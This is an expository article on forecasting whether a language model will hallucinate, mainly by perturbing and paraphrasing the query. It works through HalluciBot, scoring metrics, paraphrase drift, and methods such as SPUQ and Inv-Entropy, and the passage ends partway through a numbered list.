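# Estimating hallucination risk before a language model answers, by perturbing the query

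## What can be estimated before an answer exists?

A large language model is a program that continues text piece by piece. Its answers to questions are equally fluent whether they are true or false. A hallucination is a fluent answer that is false or that its source material does not support. Most methods for catching hallucinations examine the finished answer. A smaller body of research tries to estimate the risk earlier, from the query, which is the user's question or instruction.

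One approach is to reword the query several times, have the model answer every version, and see how often the answers fail or contradict one another. Each rewording is a perturbation, a deliberate change, usually a paraphrase, that should preserve the query's meaning. HalluciBot, a classifier from J.P. Morgan AI Research, predicts from a new query's text whether it will lead a model into error, without rewording it. Its developers perturbed several hundred thousand queries, recorded which ones produced errors, and trained a small network on the results.

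In *Is There No Such Thing As A Bad Question?*, Watson, Cho and Srishankar (2024) presented HalluciBot and asked how far the query itself predicts errors in a model's answer. Earlier work had mostly judged outputs. Some methods had a model criticise and rewrite its own answer, others inspected the probabilities of the words it had chosen, and others sampled several answers and kept the most common one. There was some reason to think the query might predict errors, since other researchers had already found models highly sensitive to changes as small as the order of the options in a multiple-choice question.

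### Why a query has a probability of error

Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and the text it has written so far (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*). The software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit.

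Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the model assigns a probability of 0.60 to Canberra, 0.30 to Sydney and 0.10 to Melbourne. (For simplicity, each name counts as a single token.) If the software samples at random in those proportions, the user gets a wrong city 40% of the time. Any single answer is right or wrong, but the query has an error probability of 0.4, which repeated sampling can estimate.

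Temperature is the setting that controls how random the draw is. The model first gives each candidate token i a raw score z_i, and the software converts the scores into probabilities with the formula

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature and the sum runs over all the candidates. At T = 1 the probabilities are the model's own. Lower values exaggerate the differences between candidates: at T = 0.5 Canberra rises from 60% to 78%. Higher values flatten them, and at T = 2 Canberra falls to 47%. As T approaches zero the software always takes the most probable token, a procedure called greedy decoding.

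A low temperature makes answers more repeatable, but not necessarily more accurate. If the probabilities of the first two cities were swapped, so that Sydney had 0.60 and Canberra, the correct answer, had 0.30, cutting the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would raise the chance of error from 70% to 80%, and greedy decoding would return Sydney every time.

Watson and colleagues generated all their answers at a temperature of 1.0, to stress-test the model and encourage variety. A service that runs the same model at a lower temperature may therefore have different error rates from the ones they measured.

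A model's answer can vary with the wording of a query as well as with sampling, because every token probability depends on the prompt. A paraphrase gives the model slightly different probabilities to draw from, even when a human reader would notice no change in meaning. The error rate of a query, p_h, accounts for this because it is the share of wrong answers among the answers to the query and its perturbations.

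The probabilities can be spread out because the model lacks knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) or because of uncertainty that more training would not remove (aleatoric uncertainty). *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the epistemic kind with the seventh decimal place of the square root of 2, which GPT-4o mini gave as 6 when it is 5, and the aleatoric kind with tomorrow's temperature. Xia and colleagues also count vague or incomplete prompts as aleatoric. These prompts are the interesting case for a forecast based on the query, because a user can fix a vague question by rewriting it, whereas a rewrite that adds no information will not supply a fact the model never learned. An error rate alone does not distinguish these two cases.

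### What counts as a hallucination

Shorinwa and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible but factually incorrect responses, which models tend to express with great confidence. They asked GPT-4o mini for the best cookbook by Jamie Feldman, a probably fictional author, and got a title that does not appear to exist. When they questioned the model's confidence, they got an apology and the title of a real book by somebody else.

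A factual error conflicts with the world, whereas an unfaithful answer conflicts with what the user supplied, such as a passage to summarise or an instruction to follow. An answer can be unfaithful but factually correct. For example, a user might paste in an old report that gives a town's population as 40,000 and ask what figure the report gives. A model that replies with the current population, 52,000, has stated a true fact about the town but misreported the document. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 tracks unfaithfulness under the name "input hallucination", which covers misrepresenting files, tool outputs or earlier messages from the user.

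Experiments need a cruder rule. Watson and colleagues compared each answer with a reference answer by approximate text matching, and counted any mismatch as a hallucination. Under that rule, "I don't know" scores the same as an invented fact, and a correct answer in unexpected words might too. Many published error rates in this field are rates of mismatch, and they probably overstate hallucination in the ordinary sense.

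Newer benchmarks score abstentions separately from wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests factual recall and penalises wrong guesses but not refusals to answer. In the December 2026 standings of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% of questions correct and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly.

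The benchmark also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. Fable 5.2's figures imply a rate of a little over half. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate in the table, at 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third lowest, at 8%. A model can do well on this measure while knowing little if it usually declines to answer when it would otherwise be wrong.

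How often a model hallucinates also depends on how willing it is to answer and on what people ask it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor on the public AA-Omniscience questions, and so gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures factual errors in conversations that users had flagged for containing them, and warns that these rates should be much higher than in normal use. The 12% figure has a similar limitation because it comes from difficult questions, answered without web search, after Artificial Analysis had removed those that were too easy for models.

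### Three question formats

Most of the experiments on query risk use short questions with known answers, in one of three formats.

An extractive question comes with a passage that contains the answer, such as "When did the bridge open?" with the passage "The bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of work". A multiple-choice question comes with options, as in "Which gas do plants absorb for photosynthesis: oxygen, carbon dioxide, nitrogen or helium?" A closed-book question, such as "Who painted *The Night Watch*?", comes with neither, so the model has to answer from memory. Watson and colleagues call closed-book questions abstractive, a word that elsewhere usually describes summaries written in new words.

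Difficulty varies widely with format. On the original, unperturbed queries in the collection, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 92% of the extractive questions correctly, 76% of the multiple-choice questions and 56% of the closed-book questions. These are different sets of questions, so the gaps are not purely an effect of format, but they are large enough that a risk score could appear to predict errors fairly well just by distinguishing the formats. Answers to questions that come with a passage can be unfaithful to it, while closed-book answers can only be factually wrong. In multiple choice with four options, random guessing is right a quarter of the time.

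### What "before generation" means

Researchers use "pre-generation" for methods with quite different requirements. What they share is that a risk score exists before the delivered answer does.

In the loosest sense of "before an answer exists", the model may already have written several trial answers, which it generates only to measure risk. In the procedure that Xia and colleagues describe, the model answers the original query and a number of paraphrases, and a similarity measure compares the results. The more the answers vary, the higher the estimated uncertainty. The method needs only text input and output, so it works on commercial models whose internals are secret. At question time it requires a source of paraphrases and several complete runs of the model, which account for most of the computation. With five paraphrases, the model writes six answers before the user sees one. Because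 there is no reference answer at that point, the method can measure disagreement among the trial answers but cannot directly detect whether they are wrong.

HalluciBot, a text classifier, estimates the probability of hallucination from only the wording of the query and a tag for the question format, without calling the language model. Most of the computation happens in training, for which Watson and colleagues collected about 2.2 million trial answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The classifier's estimates are therefore tied to that model. If an operator switches to a better model without retraining the classifier, the risk scores for the same queries will stay the same.

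The remaining sense involves a probe, a small classifier that works on a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) estimates the risk from the activations at the last token of the query, before the model has produced any response. The model has to process the query once, and the probe needs access to the activations, which users of a closed commercial service generally do not have. The paper reports 0.05 seconds per estimate, against 3.37 seconds for Llama 2 to generate a response of up to 50 tokens.

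A simpler alternative is to ask the model whether it can answer. Ji and colleagues tried this as a baseline, using a prompt that asked for only a yes or a no. Llama 2 was overconfident and heavily biased towards yes, and adding worked examples to the prompt barely helped. Llama 2 is now an old model, so this is weak evidence about current ones.

Of these methods, only the text classifier produces its score before the language model has done any work on the query.

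### How to score a forecast

Suppose a forecaster processes 1,000 queries and flags those it rates as risky. The researchers then compare the flags with the true labels. The counts below are invented.

| | Hallucinatory | Not hallucinatory | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 700 | 750 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flags that were justified, which is 150 of 250, or 60%. Recall is the share of hallucinatory queries that the forecaster caught, which is 150 of 200, or 75%. A cautious forecaster can raise recall by flagging more queries, but this usually lowers precision. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 67%. Accuracy is the share of all 1,000 queries that the forecaster classified correctly. It is 85%, only five percentage points more than a forecaster would score by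 never flagging anything.

The reason is the base rate, the share of test queries labeled "hallucinatory", which is 20% here. F1 also depends on the base rate, so an F1 score is nearly uninterpretable without it. Flagging every query takes no skill, yet it gives an F1 of 33% at a base rate of 20% and 75% at a base rate of 60%.

Precision has the same weakness when a forecaster moves from a test set to real use. The forecaster in the table catches 75% of the hallucinatory queries and wrongly flags 12.5% of the others. If those rates held, its precision would be 90% in a setting where 60% of queries were hallucinatory, but only about 11% where 2% were.

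All of these numbers require a fixed threshold above which a query is flagged, but AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinatory query gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, which makes it easier to compare across test sets, although a test set full of easy cases will still inflate it.

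Scores can rank queries well by risk and still be misleading as probabilities. They are calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the queries with a forecast risk of 30% turn out to produce hallucinations. Halving every calibrated score would ruin the calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged. Researchers often correct calibration afterwards by fitting a curve from raw scores to observed outcomes. Watson and colleagues did this with Platt scaling, a standard method.

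The base rate also depends on how researchers turn several answers into one label. Watson and colleagues label a query hallucinatory if any of its six answers is wrong. If each answer independently had a 10% chance of error, a query would get that label 47% of the time.

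## How is a query perturbed, and does it still ask the same thing?

A query's error rate depends on which other wordings the researchers try. For HalluciBot, Watson and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword each query at a temperature of 1.0, using the instruction "Rewrite the query in {n} radically different ways" with n set to 5. The model returned all five rewrites in a single reply, which discourages duplicates. It then answered the original and each rewrite once, in six separate calls, so that no answer could influence another. The whole process covered 369,837 queries and used about 718 million tokens, 84% of them for the answers.

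Only the question changed. The passage in an extractive question and the options in a multiple-choice question, including their order, stayed the same. The rewriting prompt contained neither, so the model reworded each question without seeing them.

Watson and colleagues reworded the queries because models memorise parts of their training data, which may include popular test questions and their answers. Asking such a question six times in its original wording might measure only memorisation. A model that has learned a fact should be able to state it however the user words the question.

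This reasoning works only if the rewrites ask for the same fact. HalluciBot's instruction does not require that, and its request for "radically different" versions may even discourage it. By contrast, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, told their rewriting model to preserve the original meaning and avoid negations. The paraphrasing prompt in *Uncertainty Profiles for LLMs* (2025) includes the words "without changing its meaning".

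### Other ways to perturb a query

Researchers also perturb queries in ways that have little to do with paraphrase. These methods test different things, so a changed answer is a bad sign in some and a good sign in others.

| Perturbation | What it is meant to test | Should a reliable model's answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the question | Whether the model can give the fact under any wording | No |
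| Change the instructions around the question | Whether the format of the request affects the answer | No |
| Shuffle the answer options | Whether the model chooses by content or by position | No, only the letter |
| Mask a name or other entity | Whether the answer depends on that detail | Usually yes |
| Add a clarification | Whether the question was ambiguous | Only if it was |
| Add noise to the embeddings | How the model's internal state responds to disturbance | No |

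Shuffling the options has the advantage that it leaves the meaning alone, apart from awkward options such as "both A and B". It works only for multiple choice, however, and the HalluciBot data cannot show its effect because every version of a question listed the options in the same order. (Watson and colleagues did shuffle the options in one dataset, SciQ, before the experiment began, because the correct answer always sat in the same position.)

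Masking deliberately removes information that the question depends on. Suppose a user asks what state Atchison County's namesake came from, and a researcher replaces "Atchison" with a blank. Nobody can answer the new question. If the model still confidently names a state, it is probably responding to the general pattern of the question, so in this test an unchanged answer is a sign of hallucination risk.

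Clarifications are useful for questions like "When did the war end?", which has a different answer for each war. Xia and colleagues have the model answer several clarified versions, then combine the spread of the answers with the variation from one clarification to the next. If the model gives a steady answer for each war but different answers for different wars, the uncertainty comes from the question. A clarification narrows the meaning on purpose, so it would be a mistake to treat disagreement between clarified versions like disagreement between paraphrases. *Uncertainty Profiles for LLMs* tries to separate the sources of uncertainty and uses a different prompt for each.

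A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it, and some perturbations alter these numbers instead of the words. In *Shaking to Reveal*, Luo, Fang and colleagues (2025) start with a question and a finished answer. They have the model write an extra sentence that changes the tone but not the meaning, place it after the answer, and use a small trained network to adjust the sentence's embedding. Then they measure how far the model's internal representation moves. The method improved AUROC on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, by 4.78% over the best earlier method.

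Luo and colleagues treat a large shift in the model's internal numbers as a sign of a true answer, which looks like the reverse of the idea behind HalluciBot. Their explanation is that noise can disrupt a well-supported answer, while a hallucinated one had little support to lose. But they measure this internal shift rather than a change of answer, and they train their networks to produce larger shifts for true answers than for false ones, so the direction is partly a design choice. The method also needs a finished answer, so it can only be used after generation.

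### When a rewrite asks a different question

Watson and colleagues scored their GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrites with a model that rates how grammatical and complete a question is. The rewrites averaged 0.87 and the originals 0.77. The gap was widest in datasets whose questions are often fragments. The average rose from 0.33 to 0.75 in MathQA, a set of mathematics problems, and from 0.59 to 0.96 in PIQA, which covers everyday physical tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo evidently writes clean English, but a grammatical rewrite can still change the meaning of the question.

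One of the published samples changes the question. The original, from SciQ, reads "What are found in moist forests that break down decaying plant material?", but the rewrite asks in what type of forest such organisms live. If the model answers the rewrite correctly, its answer will not match the reference, and the query's error rate will wrongly rise by a sixth. This is most likely to happen in the closed-book format, because the options in multiple choice may reveal the original question.

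Smaller changes in wording can also change the answer. One question in TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, is which English king ruled for the shortest period. Two of the rewrites replace "king" with "monarch" or "royal ruler", so a model could reasonably name Lady Jane Grey, who was queen for nine days. Drift can also make a question easier. A question in TruthfulQA is what the word "posh" originally stood for, which hints at the popular but unsupported story that it is an acronym. A rewrite that asks for the word's original meaning removes that hint.

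*MultiQ&A* (Cho and Watson, 2025), a companion study that uses the same instruction and samples, describes the rewrites as "semantically stable yet lexically diverse". This is probably true of most of them. But HalluciBot excludes the unanswerable questions in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, partly because the team could not determine whether a rewritten question was answerable from the passage. The same doubt applies, less severely, to the questions they kept.

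The group's next study has a filter. Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, asked GPT-4o for a "semantically indifferent but lexically perturbed" version of each query and kept the first six paraphrases that scored at least 0.85 for similarity to the original. For an original q and a paraphrase q′, the score is

s(q, q′) = 0.6 · cos(e(q), e(q′)) + 0.4 · ½ [P(q, q′) + P(q′, q)]

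Here e(q) is an embedding of the whole query, a list of 3,072 numbers, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. P is the match score from a second model that takes both queries together as input. Because this score can depend on which query comes first, the formula averages the two orders. A paraphrase with a cosine of 0.90 and a P of 0.80 in both orders scores 0.54 + 0.32 = 0.86 and passes. If P were 0.75 in both orders, it would score 0.84 and fail.

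A filter like this should remove rewrites that go off topic. It is less suited to catching a change in one decisive word, because both parts of the score measure general resemblance. "King" and "monarch" are close in meaning, and the questions containing them are otherwise nearly identical, so the pair would probably pass. The SciQ rewrite is harder to predict, since it shares forests, decomposers and plant material with the original and differs mainly in what it asks.

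Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers and guarantees that the set will contain the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The guarantee normally requires new questions to resemble the ones used for calibration, so rewording only the new ones can break it. In *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026) prove that the guarantee still holds for scores that combine several paraphrases if paraphrasing a paraphrase gives the same spread of results as paraphrasing the original. A paraphraser that drifts from the original meaning will fail this condition. For example, once the SciQ question has turned into one about types of forest, further rewrites will be too.

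They point out that the condition is stronger than preserving meaning. In their tests on seven multiple-choice benchmarks, the sets generally contained the correct answer at close to the guaranteed rate even when only the new questions were reworded. This is mildly reassuring about their own paraphraser, but it provides little evidence about one prompted to be "radically different".

### Six answers to one wording, or one answer to each of six

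At a temperature of 1.0, a model sometimes gives different answers to the same question. To find out what rewording adds, Watson and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer 367,240 of the queries six times each in their original wording. They compared the results with those from the six different wordings.

Part of the comparison uses Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond what chance would produce. Six answers form fifteen pairs. If five answers are "fungi" and one is "worms", ten of the fifteen pairs agree, a share of 0.67. The average share over all queries is the observed agreement, P_o. The expected agreement, P_e, is the chance that two answers drawn at random from the whole experiment would match. Then

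κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

so 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If a model chose four options equally often, P_e would be 0.25, and an observed agreement of 0.70 would give a kappa of 0.60. The reference answer plays no part in the calculation, so six identical wrong answers count as perfect agreement. Kappa also depends on how many different answers are possible, which makes comparisons within a question format safer than comparisons between formats.

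In the table, "same" means six answers to the original wording and "reworded" means one answer to each of six wordings. Kappa is multiplied by 100.

| Format | All six correct (%): same | All six correct (%): reworded | Most common answer correct (%): same | Most common answer correct (%): reworded | Kappa: same | Kappa: reworded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Extractive | 83.6 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 91.0 | 90.4 | 75.3 |
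| Multiple choice | 58.1 | 47.4 | 75.8 | 76.8 | 75.5 | 61.9 |
| Closed-book | 44.2 | 32.9 | 56.7 | 53.9 | 80.2 | 69.1 |
| All queries | 56.4 | 44.3 | 68.7 | 67.4 | 81.5 | 69.0 |

Rewording made the answers more varied. The share of queries with six correct answers fell by 12.1 points and kappa by 12.5, while the accuracy of the most common answer barely changed. Watson and colleagues concluded that rewording gives more useful labels for training HalluciBot. Cho and Watson, using similar data, emphasised the stability of the majority answer and called the model relatively robust.

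Much of the variation comes from sampling rather than wording. In the "same" procedure, a single answer was correct 68.0% of the time, but all six answers were correct for only 56.4% of queries, a loss of 11.6 points from sampling alone. Rewording the query roughly doubled that loss.

The model also answered the rewrites less accurately on average. Across all six wordings, 63.9% of answers were correct, compared with 68.6% for the original wording, which implies about 63% for the five rewrites. The gap between originals and rewrites is between five and six points in every format. This is odd if only the wording changed, because the rewrites were more grammatical. The model could have memorised the original questions, or the rewrites could have drifted in meaning.

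The extractive results give the most reason to suspect that rewording changed the questions. The answer is in the passage, which stayed the same, so rewording should matter least in this format. Yet it had the largest falls in both kappa and the all-correct rate, and the share of queries with at least one error nearly doubled, from 16.4% to 31.0%. The high starting point left more room to fall. But the falls could also come from questions whose meaning changed, because the model would then look to a different part of the passage and the matching would mark a sensible answer wrong.

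The experiment cannot separate these explanations because each rewrite changes the words and may also change the meaning. A model may give a new answer because it is sensitive to wording or because it is correctly answering a different question, and in both cases the researchers compare that answer with the reference answer to the original question.

Drift that a casual reader would hardly notice could account for much of the main result. Suppose that wording had no effect, but that a fraction d of rewrites, spread at random, had turned into questions with different answers, and that the matching marked all of those wrong. The all-correct rate would fall from 56.4% to 56.4% × (1 − d)^5. It would reach 44.3% if d were about 4.7%, or roughly one rewrite in twenty. Wording probably has some effect, however, and the true rate of drift is unknown. Among the fifty sample rewrites that the group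 published, the one about forests has plainly drifted and the two about monarchs arguably have, but the samples were chosen for display and can't be used to estimate the true rate.

For most queries, the most common of the six answers is as good as before, which limits how bad the drift can be. A stricter test would be to check whether each rewrite still has the original reference answer, then repeat the comparison using only those that do. It would also help to collect several answers to each wording, to show how much the model's answers vary within a wording as well as between wordings. *Inv-Entropy* (2025) partly does this by combining ChatGPT paraphrases with five replicated responses.

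### How much of the sensitivity comes from crude marking?

Even a faithful rewrite can lead the model to phrase a correct answer in words that a crude marking rule rejects. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) investigated how much of the reported sensitivity to prompts this explains. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates, which varied the instructions around the question, the option labels and the requested reply format, but not the question itself. They used greedy decoding to remove sampling randomness.

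Hua and colleagues then scored the models in two ways. The conventional method compared the probabilities a model assigned to the options in multiple-choice questions, and used automatic text matching for most open-ended questions. One matching rule gives "Fifty years" only half marks when the reference answer is "50 years". In the second method, they gave another language model the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and asked whether the two answers matched.

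On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 under conventional scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With a language model as judge, the standard deviation was half a point. For Llama 2, an older model, it fell from 14 points to 2, so the result is not simply due to newer models being steadier. Both kinds of scoring showed little variation on a mathematics benchmark whose matching software recognises equivalent expressions, so automatic matching evidently works well enough when it can recognise the same answer in different forms.

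These standard deviations describe average accuracy, however, which can stay the same while the answers to individual questions flip between right and wrong. Hua and colleagues had three annotators mark the answers to fifty questions per benchmark under all twelve templates, and only 73% of questions were consistently right or consistently wrong. The figure was 88% for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and 52% for GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions. Even with people doing the marking, then, more than a quarter of the questions flipped depending on the template. These flips hardly matter for comparing models, because they cancel out, but a forecast of whether one particular query will go wrong has to predict them.

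Lunardi and colleagues tested the effect of rewording the questions themselves. They had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions and tested 34 models on them. Each model had to reply with an option number, and the researchers took its most probable choice, so neither sampling nor free-text matching could add variation. On average, a model gave different answers to different wordings of the same question for 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Accuracy usually fell as well. On MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, 28 of the 34 models did worse on the paraphrases than on the originals, five did about the same and one did better.

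This rules out crude text matching as the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out drift in meaning. Lunardi and colleagues argue that their paraphrases kept the meaning, since the models were equally accurate, on average, on the first and fifth paraphrases in each set. But that would also be true if the first and fifth drifted equally often. They acknowledge that manual checks are still needed, and suggest that models may have memorised the original wording of older benchmarks, which would lower accuracy on even a perfect paraphrase. Among the larger models, the more accurate ones were also more consistent, so current models may vary less than those tested, which all date from 2024 or earlier.

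HalluciBot's data is more prone to marking errors than Lunardi and colleagues' data because more than half of its queries are closed-book questions with free-text answers. Watson and colleagues used approximate matching, which was looser for some datasets than for others. For WikiQA, they accepted any answer more than 60% similar to the reference passage, a rule that can accept a fluent answer with the wrong date. Applying the same rules to both procedures in the resampling experiment does not make the errors cancel, because a rewrite that begins "Can you explain" invites a longer reply than the original did, and six differently worded questions probably produce more varied phrasing, which makes matching errors more likely.

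*What Makes a Good Query?* replaced this scheme with a weighted score that gives 0.6 to a language model's yes-or-no verdict, 0.3 to approximate text matching and 0.1 to word overlap. An answer counts as a hallucination if the total exceeds 0.5. The verdict alone decides every case, because the other two parts can add up to at most 0.4. The change is probably an improvement. In Hua and colleagues' check, the judge's agreement with human markers, measured by a version of kappa for two raters, was 0.92 overall but only 0.67 for free-text answers about stories, where the human markers agreed with one another about as poorly.

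## How do differing answers become a risk score?

Suppose a model answers a query and five rewordings of it with X, X, X, X, Y and Z. If X is correct, two of the six answers are wrong and the query's error rate p_h is 2/6. Calculating that rate requires knowing the correct answer, so a forecast for a new question must rely on how the answers compare with one another.

One such score is the share of answers that match the most common answer, here 4/6. Another is pairwise agreement, the share of pairs that match. The four Xs account for six of the 15 pairs, so the agreement is 0.4. Entropy measures how widely the answers spread. If p_j is the share of the answers in group j, then

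H = −Σ_j p_j ln p_j

with the result in units called nats. The example gives 0.87 nats. Six identical answers would give zero, and six different ones would give the maximum, ln 6, or 1.79.

| Six answers (X is correct) | Error rate p_h | Distinct answers | Pairwise agreement | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| X X X X X X | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| X X X X Y Z | 2/6 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.87 |
| X X X Y Y Y | 3/6 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.69 |
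| Y Y Y Y X Z | 5/6 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.87 |
| Y Y Y Y Y Y | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |

Only the p_h column depends on which answer is correct. Swapping X and Y raises the error rate from 2/6 to 5/6 but leaves every other score unchanged, and six identical wrong answers (a consistent error) get the same label-free scores as six identical correct ones. The label-free scores can also rank risk differently. The second and third rows have the same pairwise agreement, but the second is riskier by entropy.

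To turn an entropy of 0.87 into a probability of error, researchers have to calibrate it on past questions with known answers. *Inv-Entropy* does this with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the uncertainty score rises.

A risk score can describe either the query or one particular answer, a distinction made in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026). Entropy describes the query, so it is the same whichever answer the service is about to deliver. A score for one answer can instead count how many of the other five answers support it, which is three for X and none for Z. This kind of score is usually more informative, but the service must hold the answer back until the score is ready.

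### Grouping free-text answers by meaning

Answers that are option letters are easy to count. Free-text answers such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" have to be grouped by meaning first, or a model that only varies its phrasing will seem uncertain.

The usual tool is a natural language inference classifier, a small model that estimates whether one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. Xia and colleagues describe the standard rule, which puts two answers in the same group only if each entails the other. The check must run both ways because a specific answer usually entails a vaguer one. For example, "She was born in Lyon" entails "She was born in France", but not the reverse, so the two answers go in separate groups. Entropy calculated over these groups is called semantic entropy.

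Grouping mistakes can change the entropy a lot when the sample is small. If the classifier fails to match one of the four Xs with the others, the groups have sizes 3, 1, 1 and 1, and the entropy rises from 0.87 to 1.24. If it wrongly merges Y with X, the entropy falls to 0.45.

Some methods skip the grouping and average a graded similarity over all pairs of answers, often by comparing their embeddings. Graded similarity suits answers that partly overlap, but "The bridge opened in 1932" and "The bridge opened in 1923" would have very similar embeddings despite the different years. In Wang and Zhang's tests, methods based on entailment generally ranked answers better than methods based on embeddings, and they attribute this to such details.

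### SPUQ: comparing the original answer with the others

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SPUQ*, were early in applying perturbation to language models' uncertainty at question time. Their method first asks ChatGPT for k paraphrases of the query in a single call. The model under test then answers the original query, q_0, and each paraphrase, q_i. If y_0 is the answer to the original and y_i the answer to a paraphrase, the confidence in y_0 is

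c = Σ_i w_i · s(y_0, y_i) / Σ_i w_i, with w_i = s(q_0, q_i)

where s is a text similarity and the sums run over the k paraphrases. The weights make a paraphrase count for less if it has moved away from the original wording. In the example, with X as the original answer, equal weights and exact matching, c is 3/5. If the paraphrase that produced Z had only half the weight of the others, c would be 3/4.5, or 0.67.

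Gao and colleagues illustrate the idea by asking GPT-3 whether the rapper Jay-Z will reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar. The correct answer is "Yes", because Jay-Z is older, but GPT-3 answered "No" with a probability of 92%. At that probability, six fresh answers to the same wording would all be "No" about 61% of the time. Four paraphrases produced two answers of "Yes" and two of "No", each with a probability of at least 83%, so the confidence in the original answer fell to 0.50. Rewording should have the greatest advantage over resampling in cases like this, where the model gives its answer a high probability under every wording but the answer changes with the wording. A single chosen example doesn't show how common such cases are.

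The SPUQ study tested five models, including GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, on four question-answering datasets. Its main measure was expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. On average, SPUQ's calibration error was about half that of the baselines, which included plain resampling. On a news summarisation task, ChatGPT's calibration error fell from 0.406 with resampling to 0.209 with SPUQ. The benefit levelled off at about five perturbed samples.

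Rewording produced only part of this gain. SPUQ could also raise the temperature, and Gao and colleagues credit both changes. When they tuned the method for GPT-4 on TruthfulQA with five development sets, every selected setting raised the temperature, and one used meaningless extra tokens instead of paraphrases. Lowering an overconfident model's scores also reduces calibration error, even if the scores separate right answers from wrong ones no better than before.

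### "Just rephrase it!": four ways to reword a question

Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, wanted a procedure simple enough for users to do by hand. They compared four rewording rules: replace words with synonyms, change the sentence structure, rewrite the whole question, or add detail. They measured the model's confidence as the share of ten reworded questions that produced the most common answer. They tested Mistral-7B and two sizes of Llama 2 on multiple-choice science questions.

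They also offer a theory of why this should work. Suppose that only two answers, A and B, are plausible, and that the model's raw score for A exceeds its score for B by g. Under greedy decoding the model always chooses A. A rewording shifts the gap by some random amount ε, and the model still chooses A if g + ε is positive. If ε follows a standard logistic distribution, this happens with probability

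1 / (1 + exp(−g))

which is exactly the probability that the model itself assigns to A. Rewording would then recover a number that commercial services often hide. If the theory holds exactly, however, rewording also inherits the model's overconfidence, because the recovered number measures the model's preference for A and not whether A is true.

Most of the headline gains are measured against a weak baseline that assigned 100% confidence to every greedy answer, so its AUROC was 0.5. A fairer comparison is with resampling, where the model answers the original wording repeatedly with random sampling. The table compares rewording with resampling on ARC-Challenge, using random sampling for both and the rewording rule with the highest AUROC for each model.

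| Model | AUROC: resampled | AUROC: reworded | Accuracy: resampled | Accuracy: reworded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral-7B | 0.600 | 0.864 | 74.6% | 54.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.602 | 0.690 | 43.6% | 30.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.753 | 0.743 | 46.2% | 39.8% |

Rewording greatly improved AUROC for Mistral-7B, but the most common answer was also wrong far more often. Yang and colleagues suggest that some rewordings destroyed the question's meaning. The AUROC figures with and without rewording therefore describe different sets of errors, and the errors that rewording added may be easy to detect.

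The Brier score is a squared error that penalises both wrong answers and misplaced confidence, so lower is better. When both methods used sampling, the best of four rewording rules had a lower Brier score than resampling in three of the nine combinations of model and dataset, and in none of those with the 13-billion-parameter model. Even this comparison favours rewording, because the best rule was chosen after the results were known. A service could avoid the loss of accuracy by using the reworded questions only to measure risk and giving users the answer to the original question.

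### Inv-Entropy: ten wordings, fifty answers

In *Inv-Entropy* (2025), ChatGPT writes nine paraphrases of the query, and the model answers the original and each paraphrase five times, for a total of 50 answers. The calculation has four steps.

1. Pick one of the five answers to each wording at random.
2. Build a 10 × 10 table of similarities between the wordings and another between the chosen answers. Divide each row by its total, so that the rows become probabilities. Call the results P_x for the wordings and P_y for the answers.
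3. Multiply the tables to get P_y P_x, and take the ten entries on its diagonal, d_i. Each is the probability that a random walk starting at answer i, stepping to a similar answer and then to a similar wording, ends at wording i.
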